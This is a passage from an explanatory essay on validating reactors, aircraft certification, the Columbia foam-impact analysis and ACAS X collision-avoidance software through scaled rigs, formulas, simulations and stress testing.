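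Leaving out the worst 5% of cases is less lax than it looks beside the one-in-a-billion targets for aircraft, because the 5% applies only once a large cooling pipe has broken, which should itself be very rare. A case hotter than T may also still be far below the limit, but the runs don't show how much hotter those cases get.

### NuScale's rig at Oregon State

NuScale's rig was originally built to test an earlier reactor design, which Oregon State University, a national laboratory in Idaho and the engineering firm Nexant-Bechtel developed between 2000 and 2003. NuScale leased the rig from 2008 and modified it to match its own reactor. NuScale wrote in its scaling report that the rig was for studying small-break accidents in a single module, in support of certification. According to NuScale, a later version, NIST-2, reproduced the whole module and its cooling pool.

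Houser and colleagues report that the rig has a third of the reactor's length and 1/253 of its volume, and that events take the same time in both. The rig's cross-section is therefore about 1/84 of the reactor's, and its width about 1/9. NuScale's *NPM technical specifications* (2026) lists the current module's containment vessel as 23.2 metres tall and 4.6 metres wide. Scaled down by the same ratios, the vessel would be a tube 7.7 metres tall and half a metre across.

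Events normally run faster in a shorter rig, as they do in PUMA, but NuScale's rig keeps them at their real speed. Its loop is a third as long as the reactor's, so the water must move at a third of the speed to go round in the same time. The difference in weight between the hot and cold columns of water drives the flow, and it is also a third of the reactor's if the temperatures match. Friction grows with the square of the speed, so at a third of the speed it would be only a ninth of the reactor's. The two balance only if the rig's loop resists the flow three times as strongly as the reactor's would at the same speed. The formula for natural circulation in Bhowmik, Sabharwall and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in Integral and Separate Effects Experiments for Water-Cooled Small Modular Reactors*, gives the same factor of three.

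The walls are harder to deal with because, by the arithmetic used for the 1/48 rig, a vessel one-ninth as wide has nine times as much wall area for each litre it holds. The containment wall is part of this reactor's emergency cooling, since steam condenses on it and gives up its heat to the pool. An uncorrected copy would exaggerate this cooling, which was the process NuScale most needed to demonstrate.

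The NRC's review standard requires a scaling analysis that identifies such distortions and evaluates how they affect the comparison between the program and the rig, but it sets no maximum for them.

NuScale's test plan covered loss-of-coolant accidents, other accidents, flow stability and start-up. Houser and colleagues report that the company had completed much of the loss-of-coolant testing and analysed it with NRELAP5, its own simulation program. NRC staff watched some of the tests. After the first results and calculations, NuScale raised the water level in the pool and the pressure the containment vessel must withstand, to cover some of the uncertainties. Strengthening a vessel is often cheaper than measuring a rig's error exactly. The NRC then checked whether the model accounted for the uncertainties and accepted the remaining margin.

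NuScale tested some parts at full length or as real hardware. A laboratory in Ontario used electricity to heat a full-length copy of a fuel assembly at full power, to find out when the slow natural flow would no longer cool it enough. Another laboratory, in Piacenza, Italy, tested full-length steam generator tubes. NuScale also ran demonstration tests of the emergency cooling valves and had to modify the valves as a result.

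Each of these emergency valves includes a smaller inadvertent actuation block valve, which keeps the main valve shut while the reactor is at high pressure. Opening the main valves too soon could damage the fuel. Reactor safety analyses normally assume that one active component fails in addition to the original fault. In 2019, the agency's commissioners told the staff to review NuScale's accident analysis without assuming that a block valve failed to close. They cited the agency's safety goals and its policy of considering how likely a failure is. The accident analysis therefore leaves that failure out because of the valve's expected reliability, which a whole-system rig does not measure.

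### What the first certification left unresolved

In NuScale's reactor, water boils inside the steam generator tubes rather than around the outside, as it does in ordinary pressurised water reactors. Boiling inside a long tube can be unstable. If the flow into the tube dips briefly, the water boils earlier and a lighter stretch of steam travels up the tube. The resistance to the flow changes only as that stretch moves, so the correction comes late and overshoots. The flow can then rise and fall repeatedly, and may even reverse for part of each cycle. Engineers call this density wave oscillation and usually suppress it by fitting a restriction at the inlet of each tube.

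In an early version of its application, NuScale stated that its restrictors preclude "density wave oscillations". In the next version, it stated that they served "to reduce flow oscillations to acceptable limits", and in a later one, only that they would "reduce the potential" for oscillations. The NRC's staff had relied on the earlier wording in their safety evaluation, and noticed the inconsistencies only after issuing an advanced version of that evaluation.

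The change of wording mattered because, once NuScale stopped claiming that oscillations could not happen, it needed to show that the restrictors would survive them. It had tested various restrictor designs only with water flowing steadily forwards, so reverse flow was outside the tests' validation domain.

The simulation had the same gap. NuScale's application said the company had validated NRELAP5 for these oscillations and referred readers to another section for the details, but NRC staff found no such validation there. In June 2020, NuScale corrected the text and left the job of developing a suitable method to whoever later applied to build a plant.

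A broken restrictor could damage several tubes at once. The NRC said that such damage could disrupt the natural circulation that cools the core and interfere with emergency cooling, and that NuScale's accident analyses did not include it. The agency concluded that the company had not shown it met the relevant requirements.

It certified the design anyway, but excluded this issue. A certification normally settles the issues it covers, so a company applying to build the reactor doesn't have to argue them again. The NRC declared three issues unsettled: the steam generators, radiation passing through the gaps for pipes in a shielding wall, and possible leaks from a system that monitors combustible gas after an accident. An applicant for a licence to build and operate a plant has to supply the missing evidence on all three.

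Excluding an unresolved issue from an approval suits evidence from proxies, which often cover most of a design well and one part badly. Without this option, the NRC would have had to reject six years of mostly acceptable work or approve steam generators based on tests that left out the problem. The agency justified the exclusion by saying that the issue was isolated and did not affect the rest of its review. The issue could reasonably be treated as isolated in the paperwork, but less so in the reactor, because the agency had itself explained how failed tubes could affect emergency cooling. The public's protection comes from the requirement that the applicant resolve the issue to get a licence.

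The exclusion also shifts the burden to companies that want to build the reactor. In a public comment on the draft rule, the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, complained that the open issues created uncertainty for these companies and suggested that the industry treat the issues as general research problems. The NRC (2022) took no position on that suggestion.

Critics thought the issue of diluted reactor water should also have stayed open. Reactor water contains dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, so the steam condenses into water with very little boron. If a pocket of this water reached the core, it could restart the chain reaction. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the emergency cooling design was still incomplete and needed changes to deal with this risk.

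The NRC disagreed. Its staff had studied the physics themselves and concluded that boron dilution was unlikely to damage the core. But the objection concerns a known weakness of reactor simulations. The IAEA report lists uneven boron dilution among the accidents that whole-system programs simulate worst, because they treat the water in each part of the plant as well mixed. Analysts therefore often use separate methods for such accidents, and the NRC did not rely on NuScale's analysis alone.

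### The larger design approved in 2025

By the time the certification took effect, NuScale had applied for approval of a more powerful version, the US460. A US460 plant has up to six modules, and according to the NRC, each produces 250 megawatts of heat, up from 160, and about 77 megawatts of electricity. Because each module produces over 50% more heat, NuScale could not assume that the old stability results still applied.

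This time, the NRC raised the oscillations before its review began. In November 2022, it checked a draft of the application and named the analysis of density wave oscillations among the most challenging topics (NRC, 2022). The following month, NuScale submitted a separate report on a method for calculating how far a module is from the point at which oscillations start. In a revised version, *Methodology for the Determination of the Onset of Density Wave Oscillations (DWO)*, NuScale asks the agency to approve the method.

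The NRC's staff asked for the measurements behind it. They called the missing test data a gap and objected that, without the data, they could not compare the program's predictions with the test results. NuScale gave them data on oscillations from tests it ran in Piacenza in 2022. This was a substantial improvement, because the earlier application had offered no validation for oscillations.

In its 2023 rule, the NRC had called for both a prediction of when oscillations start and a method for calculating the loads on the tubes once the flow was swinging and reversing. Tests that stop at the onset don't show how well a program predicts what follows, which it can get wrong even if it predicts the onset accurately.

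The application also left some stability work to future licence applicants. It required them to demonstrate that a module remains stable in normal operation and during power changes when certain automatic controls respond to the reactor's output. The NRC questioned how this requirement fitted with the application's own analysis of oscillations. The control system and the steam generators can affect each other, so a test of the tubes alone would not show that a module is stable.

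In 2025 the NRC gave the US460 a standard design approval, which is less binding than the 2023 certification. According to the agency's description, which appears in a report by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2019), an American policy group, the staff reach firm conclusions, but the approval doesn't stop anyone from reopening the issues when a company applies to build a plant.

Some of the evidence can come only from a finished reactor. The NRC accepted NuScale's case on most kinds of vibration in the original design, on the understanding that the company would check the steam generator tubes in another test rig. Start-up tests would then have to confirm that the water flow did not cause harmful vibration in any component.

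## Calculation in place of a test: an airliner antenna and the Columbia foam strike

Reactor designers calculate accidents because nobody can stage them, but aircraft makers can fly most of the tests they need. Anyone who wants to replace a flight test with a calculation therefore has to persuade a regulator that the calculation would reveal as much. The industry calls this use of calculation certification by analysis. *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (2025) describes aircraft certification as "fundamentally built upon physical testing", even for minor modifications. Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, who wrote the paper and work for Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), want calculation to replace some of those tests.

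Flight tests are slow, and a few are dangerous. Keith Button reports in *Aerospace America* that manufacturers typically need 12 to 18 months to fly all the required manoeuvres. In April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed in New Mexico during a test of take-off with one engine idling, killing all four people aboard. American investigators found that Gulfstream had not checked its planned take-off speeds in a simulation. A simulation could have shown that the pilot would not get the jet safely into the air at the target speed.

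Yet simulations are least accurate when a wing is close to stalling. Juan Alonso, a Stanford aerospace professor whom Button interviewed, says the usual method's estimate of a wing's maximum lift can differ by 10% to 15% from that of a more accurate method. Lift grows with the square of speed, so this changes the estimate of the aircraft's minimum flying speed by about 5% to 7%. A calculation with that much error can't replace the flight test, but it can be accurate enough to justify calling off a test whose planned speed is badly wrong.

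### An antenna on the roof

Many airliners carry a satellite antenna on top of the fuselage, under a streamlined cover called a radome. Bekemeyer and colleagues use an example about 3 metres long, 1.2 metres wide and 33 centimetres high. Manufacturers often add these antennas to aircraft types that regulators have already certified.

The rule at stake, paragraph 25.251(b) in both the US and European regulations for large aeroplanes, deals with vibration and buffeting. Air that used to flow smoothly along the fuselage may break away from the surface behind the antenna's cover, or shock waves may form around the cover. Either can make the flow unsteady and shake the aircraft.

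The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have both accepted airflow calculations for this rule, according to a 2021 guide to certification by analysis from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The calculation must show that the cover does not affect the aircraft's original compliance. Manufacturers have certified large antennas by analysis since the early 2000s, on aircraft including versions of the Airbus A330 and the Boeing 737.

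EASA also specified the type of program in a passage that Bekemeyer and colleagues quote: "a full Navier-Stokes code with robust turbulence modelling is needed". The Navier-Stokes equations express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in a moving fluid. Simpler methods leave out the air's viscosity, and with it the slow layer of air next to the aircraft's skin where separation begins. A full code includes that layer but cannot calculate every small eddy around an airliner. The usual version, RANS, therefore calculates an averaged flow and estimates the effect of the eddies with a turbulence model, which is partly fitted to experiments.

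The argument holds for an antenna for several reasons. The aircraft has already flown its vibration tests without the cover, so the calculation only has to account for what the cover changes. In cruise, the air mostly follows the surface, and Alonso says RANS and the more detailed method give the same predictions when it does. The code also doesn't have to calculate how violently a separated flow would shake the aircraft, because if the results show separation or strong shocks, the manufacturer can reshape the cover or go back to flight testing.

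The argument is weakest at the highest speeds. The aircraft in the challenge problem cruises at 85% of the speed of sound, but the analysis has to cover speeds up to 96%, where shock waves are stronger and more likely to make the flow separate.

Regulators also limit when analysis can replace a test. Rob Gregg, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for commercial aircraft, told Button that the FAA accepts analysis for minor changes, such as an antenna already certified on a related aircraft. Willem Doeland of EASA said his agency decides case by case and asks for more testing the further a design departs from what it knows. The manufacturer must already have validated its model with flight and ground tests.

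Even for the antenna, calculating the airflow covers only part of what the regulations require. Bekemeyer and colleagues list ten regulatory paragraphs relevant to such a cover and say the list is incomplete. The load from a bird strike usually determines how strong the cover must be.

### Predicting flights that nobody has flown

In the challenge problem, different teams analyse the same antenna and compare their methods. They have to calculate the air pressure on the cover, work out how much of the load reaches each of nine attachment points, and check that the pins there will hold. The teams are due to present results in January 2027.

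The organisers want to know the predictive capability of each entrant's tools. They define this as the use of a computational model to predict the state of a physical system, with the relevant uncertainties, in conditions where nobody has validated the model. For certification by analysis, those conditions are the flights that the manufacturer hopes to skip, so it has no measurements from them and must rely on the prediction.

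To pass the check, each pin needs a reserve factor (its strength divided by its load) of at least one. If a pin can carry 13 kilonewtons and the calculated load is 10, the factor is 1.3. The pin would still pass if the load were 20% higher, with a factor of 1.08, but if the load were 40% higher, the factor would fall to 0.93. If the calculated load could be that far off, the engineer needs to know how likely such an error is, and the regulator has to decide what probability of failure it will accept.

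Bekemeyer and colleagues identify 21 sources of uncertainty and ask entrants to deal with ten of them. The hardest is model form uncertainty, the error from equations that do not match reality, which only measurements can reveal. Wind-tunnel data exist for the airliner without the antenna and for air flowing over simple bumps, but an error measured on a simple bump may not apply to a bump on an aircraft. When the paper came out, the team was looking for ways to obtain measurements for the exercise but had no firm commitments.

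Engineers and regulators also haven't agreed on how much confidence is enough. The organisers left this question out of the exercise because it needs much more discussion with the authorities. Alonso suggests that a simulation should guarantee the aircraft will meet its safety threshold in 99.9999% to 99.99999% of cases.

By the 3/p rule, demonstrating even the lower of Alonso's figures by random sampling would take about three million runs without a failure. Alonso puts one RANS run for a whole aircraft at two to four hours on 500 processor cores, so three million runs would take at least 680 years on those cores. A surrogate model would save time but add its own error. As with the 59 reactor runs, the sampling would also miss any error that all the runs shared.

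Regulators ask for a level of safety equivalent to that of a flight test, but flight tests have errors too, because wind, temperature and small flaws in a wing's leading edge affect the results. Bekemeyer and colleagues concede that the current process contains many uncertainties that nobody has quantified. People trust it because decades of use have produced safe aircraft. A new method has no such record, and building one requires additional measurements, including repeated tests to measure how much results vary. A programme meant to reduce testing may therefore need more testing at first.

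### The Crater formula

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers estimated the damage while the shuttle was in orbit.

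Heat-resistant tiles covered the underside of the wing. Panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a much harder material, covered its leading edge. For the tiles, Boeing's engineers used a formula called Crater:

p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth the debris penetrates, L and d are the debris's length and diameter, and ρ_P is its density. V is the component of its velocity at right angles to the surface, and V* is the velocity needed to break the tile's coating. S_T is the tile's compressive strength and ρ_T its density. If the debris's length and diameter both double, the predicted depth doubles.

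Crater is a surrogate model fitted to experiments. Its units balance only if the constant 0.0195 has units, as is common in fitted formulas. Engineers wrote the original equation in 1966 to estimate damage from micrometeoroids, then adapted it for shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. They mostly used it on launch days to judge whether small pieces of ice falling from the tank could cause damage.

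The board compared the range over which Crater had been validated with the values in the Columbia analysis:

| Quantity | Validated range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of debris | up to 3 cubic inches | about 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter, d | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter, L/d | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density of debris, in pounds per cubic foot | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
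| Speed, in feet per second | up to 810 | about 700 |

The foam's density, speed and ratio of length to diameter were all inside the range, but its volume was far outside it. Three cubic inches is about the volume of a golf ball, and 1,200 cubic inches, nearly 20 litres, is 400 times as much. During the mission, the engineers believed the foam could be as much as 640 times the volume, because one of their estimates put it at 20 by 16 by 6 inches.

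Matching L/d was not enough to make the small tests similar to the foam strike. The test projectiles hit single tiles, but a block 20 inches long could hit several at once, along with the joints between them. The formula has no term for the size of the debris relative to a tile.

Nobody had tested larger debris because engineers did not believe any could hit the shuttle. But a piece of foam 19 by 12 inches had come off the same part of the tank in 1983, and one about 26 by 10 inches in 1992. Tests with foam in 1999 still used small projectiles.

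### Why the engineers discounted the result

Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the thickness of the tile. If that was correct, hot gas could reach the aluminium underneath during re-entry and burn through it.

The engineers had two reasons for thinking the damage would be less severe. In tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the experimenters found, so people regarded it as conservative. Crater also ignored the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the fragile material above.

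The first reason applies a result from small debris to a piece hundreds of times larger, and an invented example shows how this can fail. Suppose debris d inches across makes a hole whose real depth, in some unit, is d^1.5, while a formula predicts 2d. The formula predicts about 3.2 times the real depth for debris 0.4 inches across, and 1.4 times the real depth at 2 inches. Every test between those sizes would show the formula overestimating the depth. But above 4 inches the formula underestimates it, and at 6 inches it predicts 12 when the real depth is 14.7.

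Crater's curve may not cross the real one in this way. The board says only that Crater overestimates damage within its validated limits and that its precision outside them is unknown. A model's conservatism within its validated limits is therefore no evidence that it is conservative outside them. The small emergency-cooling rigs had likewise erred in both directions within a single accident.

In the invented example, the margin in the tests shrinks as the debris gets larger, which is a warning. An engineer would see this trend by plotting the error against size, but would miss it by noting only that every prediction was on the safe side.

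The second reason was better because the formula left out a physical feature that would make the hole shallower. But this did not establish how much shallower, and a layer that stops a golf-ball-sized piece of ice may not stop a 20-litre block.

Like Crater, the antenna calculation extrapolates to conditions that nobody has measured. But its equations come from conservation laws that hold at any size, although its turbulence model is not guaranteed to. It also starts from an aircraft that has already passed its flight tests and only has to predict a small change. The foam analysis had no comparable large impact to start from.

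### From ice to foam

We can't tell from the accident whether the engineers were right about the tiles, because the fatal hole was in the leading edge. For the leading edge, they used a similar formula, calibrated in 1984 by firing cylinders of ice, 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, at carbon panels. Those tests were meant to help designers choose the thickness of the panels, at a time when ice was thought to be the only realistic threat to them.

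According to the formula, debris would penetrate a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. A separate study of where the foam might have gone found 15 possible impacts, only one of which was on the leading edge, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. They did not calculate a new limit. Some of them were uneasy about the conclusion, but nobody analysed the panels further.

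Foam is less damaging than a piece of ice of the same size and speed. But each ice cylinder in the 1984 tests would have weighed about 34 grams, while the foam weighed about 760 grams, or 22 times as much, so the calculation was far outside its test data even before anyone adjusted it for density.

On 24 January, the engineers told Don McCormack, a NASA manager, that they didn't know where the foam had struck and that they were using Crater far outside its database. An hour later, McCormack summarised their work to the managers in charge of the mission. He mentioned uncertainty about the foam's size, angle and point of impact, but called Crater the engineers' "official evaluation tool" and did not say that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the test projectiles. He reported no sign of a burn-through. The managers asked no technical questions, and the minutes of the meeting left out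 the foam strike.

Engineers had already asked for military images of the wing, which might have let them observe its condition instead of estimating it. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. The engineers then learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need" for the images, which they couldn't do without knowing more about the damage. An aircraft maker that wants to skip a flight test must show that its calculation is good enough, whereas NASA's engineers had to show that theirs was inadequate before they could get the images. Crater's result was too uncertain to establish that the wing was damaged or that it was safe, but it was a good reason to inspect the wing.

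The shuttle's record also reassured managers. According to a briefing before an earlier launch, no foam strike in 112 flights had caused damage that threatened safety. But the board found only six earlier flights on which foam had come off this part of the tank, and NASA had overlooked the foam loss on two of them at the time. If those six flights were comparable trials, they would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of disaster was below 39% each time.

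### Firing foam at a wing

After the accident, the board commissioned the Southwest Research Institute in Texas to analyse the impact independently. According to the board's *Impact Modeling* (2003), investigators used the results to predict damage and choose the conditions for impact tests. The institute then fired foam from a gas cannon at a mock-up of the wing's leading edge. The news site Spaceflight Now reported that in June 2003 a 1.7-pound block travelling at 768 feet per second visibly cracked a carbon panel taken from another shuttle.

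On 7 July, the team fired a 1.67-pound block at 777 feet per second. Graham Warwick wrote in FlightGlobal that the block punched a hole about 40 centimetres square and that the damage surprised the testers. A later measurement put the hole at 16 by 17 inches. Spaceflight Now reported that the impact also broke an internal fitting and cracked the material around it.

The test showed that foam could make such a hole, but not that the hole in Columbia was exactly this size. Separately, data from an onboard recorder placed the breach in the panels of the left wing's leading edge, and the recovered wreckage pointed to panel 8, the panel that the foam struck in the July test.

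The two shots differed by about 1% in speed and 2% in weight, yet one cracked a panel and the other blew a hole through one. The board's findings, as published by Spaceflight Now, describe damage ranging from cracks to the 16-by-17-inch hole. Crater predicts a slightly deeper crater for a slightly faster or heavier projectile. But a brittle panel can crack under one impact and shatter under a nearly identical one, so even a formula calibrated with large blocks of foam might not have predicted which would happen.

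## ACAS X: collision-avoidance software judged on simulated encounters

Airliners carry a system that warns pilots when they are about to hit another aircraft and tells them how to avoid it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours. By the 3/p rule, a new warning system would need almost two billion flight hours without a collision to show from experience alone that it keeps the rate that low. The world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, so reaching that total would take about 26 years. The designers of the newest system, ACAS X, therefore judged it mainly on simulated encounters.

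ACAS X's predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), is the last layer of protection when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. In roughly the final minute before a possible collision, it first alerts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues an advisory, such as to climb, descend or level off, but never to turn.

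Engineers wrote TCAS as a set of rules. The program extends both flight paths in straight lines and checks whether the aircraft will soon come too close. If so, it calculates what would happen if the pilot waited five seconds and then climbed or descended. It picks the direction that leaves the larger gap, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

Pilots don't always respond to TCAS as its rules assume. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and another to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, write that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had noticed this and reversed its advice to the second crew, as a later version can. TCAS also alerts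 pilots who are in no danger. In several years of American monitoring data, about half of its advisories concerned aircraft flying 500 feet apart vertically in good visibility, which is normal procedure. Designers found these problems hard to fix because changing one rule could affect safety and alert rates in ways they couldn't easily predict.

### A table of best actions

ACAS X looks up its advice in a table of numbers computed in advance. ACAS Xa is for airliners, ACAS Xu and sXu are for drones, and ACAS Xr will extend the system to helicopters.

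The designers set up the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices with uncertain results. The state is everything the system takes into account. For climb and descend advice, it consists of the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The actions are the possible advisories, including none. A probability model describes what may happen next, including random accelerations by the other aircraft and varying delays before the pilot responds. The designers assign a very large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

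The expected cost Q of choosing action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

C is the immediate cost, P is the probability of moving to state s′ at the next step, and the sum covers all possible next states. The minimum is the cost of the best action a′ available in s′. The costs at each step depend on those at the next, so the computer starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards, a method called dynamic programming.

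In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an advisory a penalty of 10. One step before the aircraft meet, doing nothing leaves a 5% chance of collision, for an expected penalty of 50. Telling the pilot to climb reduces the chance to 0.5%, for an expected penalty of 10 + 5 = 15. Climbing is the best action, so the state is assigned a penalty of 15. One step earlier, suppose that an aircraft without an advisory has a 20% chance of ending up in that state and is otherwise safe. Waiting has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 15 = 3, less than the 10 for an advisory, so the system issues no advisory yet.

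In 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues wrote that the real problem might need 10 million states, but a desktop computer could fill in the table in about ten minutes. The table took up about 300 megabytes. On board, the system takes new measurements every second. Because these are imprecise, it assigns probabilities to a set of possible states, uses them to average the table's penalties for each advisory, and picks the advisory with the lowest average. Designers also add some penalties by hand, for example to discourage descents close to the ground.

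Some of the results surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the table may delay its advice until it is clearer which one will end up higher. But the advice is only optimal for the model used to compute it. In a simplified version that Kochenderfer and colleagues describe, pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, so the table gives no advice in the last five seconds, even to a pilot who could react in three. The actual table avoids this by assuming a range of delays.

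### Making encounters from radar recordings

Dangerous encounters are too rare for radar recordings alone to provide enough tests. Researchers therefore build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close to each other, and use it to generate new encounters.

The American model is based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Its developers picked out the encounters and fitted two Bayesian networks to them, which represent how the probability of one quantity depends on others. The first network generates the starting conditions, and the second generates the changes from one moment to the next. The dependencies matter because aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that drew altitude and speed independently would produce too many unrealistic flights.

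EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, adapted the American model to test ACAS Xa against TCAS. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes radar data from over 12 million flight hours in nine countries. The team removed the effect of recorded TCAS advisories from the flight paths, because otherwise the simulated aircraft would have started avoiding each other before the system under test gave any advice.

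Only 22,876 recorded encounters were suitable for the safety model, and the aircraft in these could still be up to half a nautical mile apart horizontally. The team treated the size of this gap as luck, and generated encounters with similar movements but a horizontal gap of less than 500 feet. Whether the aircraft nearly collided then depended on their vertical movements, which the advisories change.

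The team simulated 9 million encounters, about 390 for each one used to build the model, and describes them as equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. The extra encounters add no information about how real aircraft behave, just as the 50,000 samples from the reactor response surfaces add none about the real reactor.

### Measuring the risk

In each simulation, researchers check for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. Using NMACs as a proxy for collisions lets the simulator treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision.

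The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of an NMAC with the system / probability of an NMAC without it

Suppose 10,000 simulated encounters produce 200 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) when no aircraft carries a warning system. Researchers add the system, run the same encounters again and get eight. The risk ratio is 8/200, or 4%, so the system has removed 96% of the risk. Six of the eight might be unresolved NMACs, which the system failed to prevent. The other two would be induced NMACs, which would not have happened if the pilots had received no advice.

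The ratio depends heavily on which aircraft carry the system and whether their pilots follow its advisories. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) ran 500,000 encounters from the American model and found a risk ratio of 1.59% for TCAS version 7.1 when both aircraft responded to their advisories. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of about eight when only one aircraft has it, or a risk ratio of about 12%.

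In the 2012 tests by Kochenderfer and colleagues, an early version of ACAS X had a risk ratio of 4.8%, compared with 9.0% for TCAS. EUROCONTROL later compared ACAS Xa with TCAS 7.1 and obtained the following results for pilots who follow their advisories:

| Measure | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all encounters | about 4.9% | 3.7% to 4.2% |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped | below 0.2% | below 0.2% |
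| Recorded encounters that triggered an advisory | 1,376 | 572 |
| Very close recorded encounters without a corrective advisory, out of 86 | 2 | 13 |

The lower figure of 3.7% applies when the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite position. In the European study, ACAS Xa reduced the risk by 16% to 24% relative to TCAS, compared with about 46% in the 2012 tests. The two studies used different versions of the software and different encounters, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the American designers had repeatedly adjusted ACAS X after running it on their own test encounters, and software usually performs best on the tests used to tune it. The European result is therefore the better guide to how ACAS X will perform on encounters it wasn't tuned on.

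ACAS Xa's biggest safety advantage over TCAS came when both aircraft had a system but one pilot ignored it. In those encounters, the risk was up to 47% lower. ACAS Xa also issued far fewer alerts, which matters for safety because pilots who get many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

The last row of the table was a problem for approval. European acceptance criteria from 2015 required corrective advisories in at least 95% of very close encounters, and listed this among the requirements the system must "absolutely" satisfy. ACAS Xa issued them in 85%. EUROCONTROL still recommended accepting it, because the missed encounters involved aircraft closing very slowly and the simulations showed no resulting increase in collision risk. It also pointed out that the criteria were written to guide development, not to decide on deployment. The trade-off is reasonable if the simulations are right,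 but it replaces a simple requirement that anyone could check against radar data with a conclusion that depends on the encounter model.

### Searching for failures

A new system can perform better on average and still handle some kinds of encounter worse than the old one. EUROCONTROL looked for such encounters and found that between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa caused significantly more NMACs than TCAS. Many of these came from vertical chases, in which both aircraft were climbing or both were descending. ACAS Xa sometimes issued a level-off instruction that took one aircraft through the other's altitude.

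The problem was small compared with ACAS Xa's overall benefit, and finding it took a lot of computing. EUROCONTROL devoted 6.6 million of its 9 million encounters to this combination of altitude and equipment, then scaled the results down to match real traffic. Importance sampling uses the same idea to estimate rare risks. If a simulation generates a dangerous encounter 50 times as often as it occurs in real traffic, each NMAC from that encounter counts as a fiftieth of one. Developers of driverless cars use similar methods to simulate rare crashes.

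Stress testing makes encounters as difficult as possible, for instance by making the aircraft climb faster or accelerate suddenly. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) analysed about 8.4 million encounters from a stress test of TCAS. Some were impossible to resolve because the other aircraft swerved just as TCAS chose its advice. A large number of failures in such a test may therefore show only that the test was unfair.

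Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable path to failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest score. The program tries to cause an NMAC by controlling the simulator's chance events, which for ACAS X include sensor errors and variations in how pilots respond. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the program chooses seeds, the numbers from which the simulator produces its random values, because controlling every part of such a complicated simulator directly would be difficult.

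A path that ends without an NMAC gets an unlimited penalty. Any other path scores the sum of the logarithms of its steps' probabilities:

score = log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₙ

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path gets the highest score. Suppose one path to an NMAC needs three unlucky events, each with a probability of one in ten, and another needs a single event with a probability of one in 100,000. The first path has a probability of one in 1,000, so the program scores it higher, and engineers would also want to fix that failure first.

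*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that researchers applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X. The method can find weaknesses that engineers would not have thought to test for, but it doesn't prove that no others exist. A path that is improbable in the simulator may be more likely in real flight if the simulator's model of pilots and sensors is wrong. Researchers have since applied the method to driverless cars and language models.

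### Neural networks in place of the table

The drone version can also tell an aircraft to turn. For turns, the state has seven quantities instead of five: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, the relative heading of the two aircraft, each aircraft's speed, the previous advisory and the time until they are too close vertically. If each quantity could take ten values, the number of states would rise from 100,000 to 10 million.

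The resulting table was too large for aircraft computers of the time. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes training a neural network to approximate it. The network is a surrogate model for the table, which was itself computed from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave. To keep the calculation fast, the researchers divided the table into parts and trained a small network for each.

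Researchers still use a set of 45 such networks to test verification methods. According to *MUC-G4* (2025), each has five inputs and scores five options: no advice, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. Each network has 300 neurons in six hidden layers. If the layers are equal in size, each network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, and the whole set has about 600,000.

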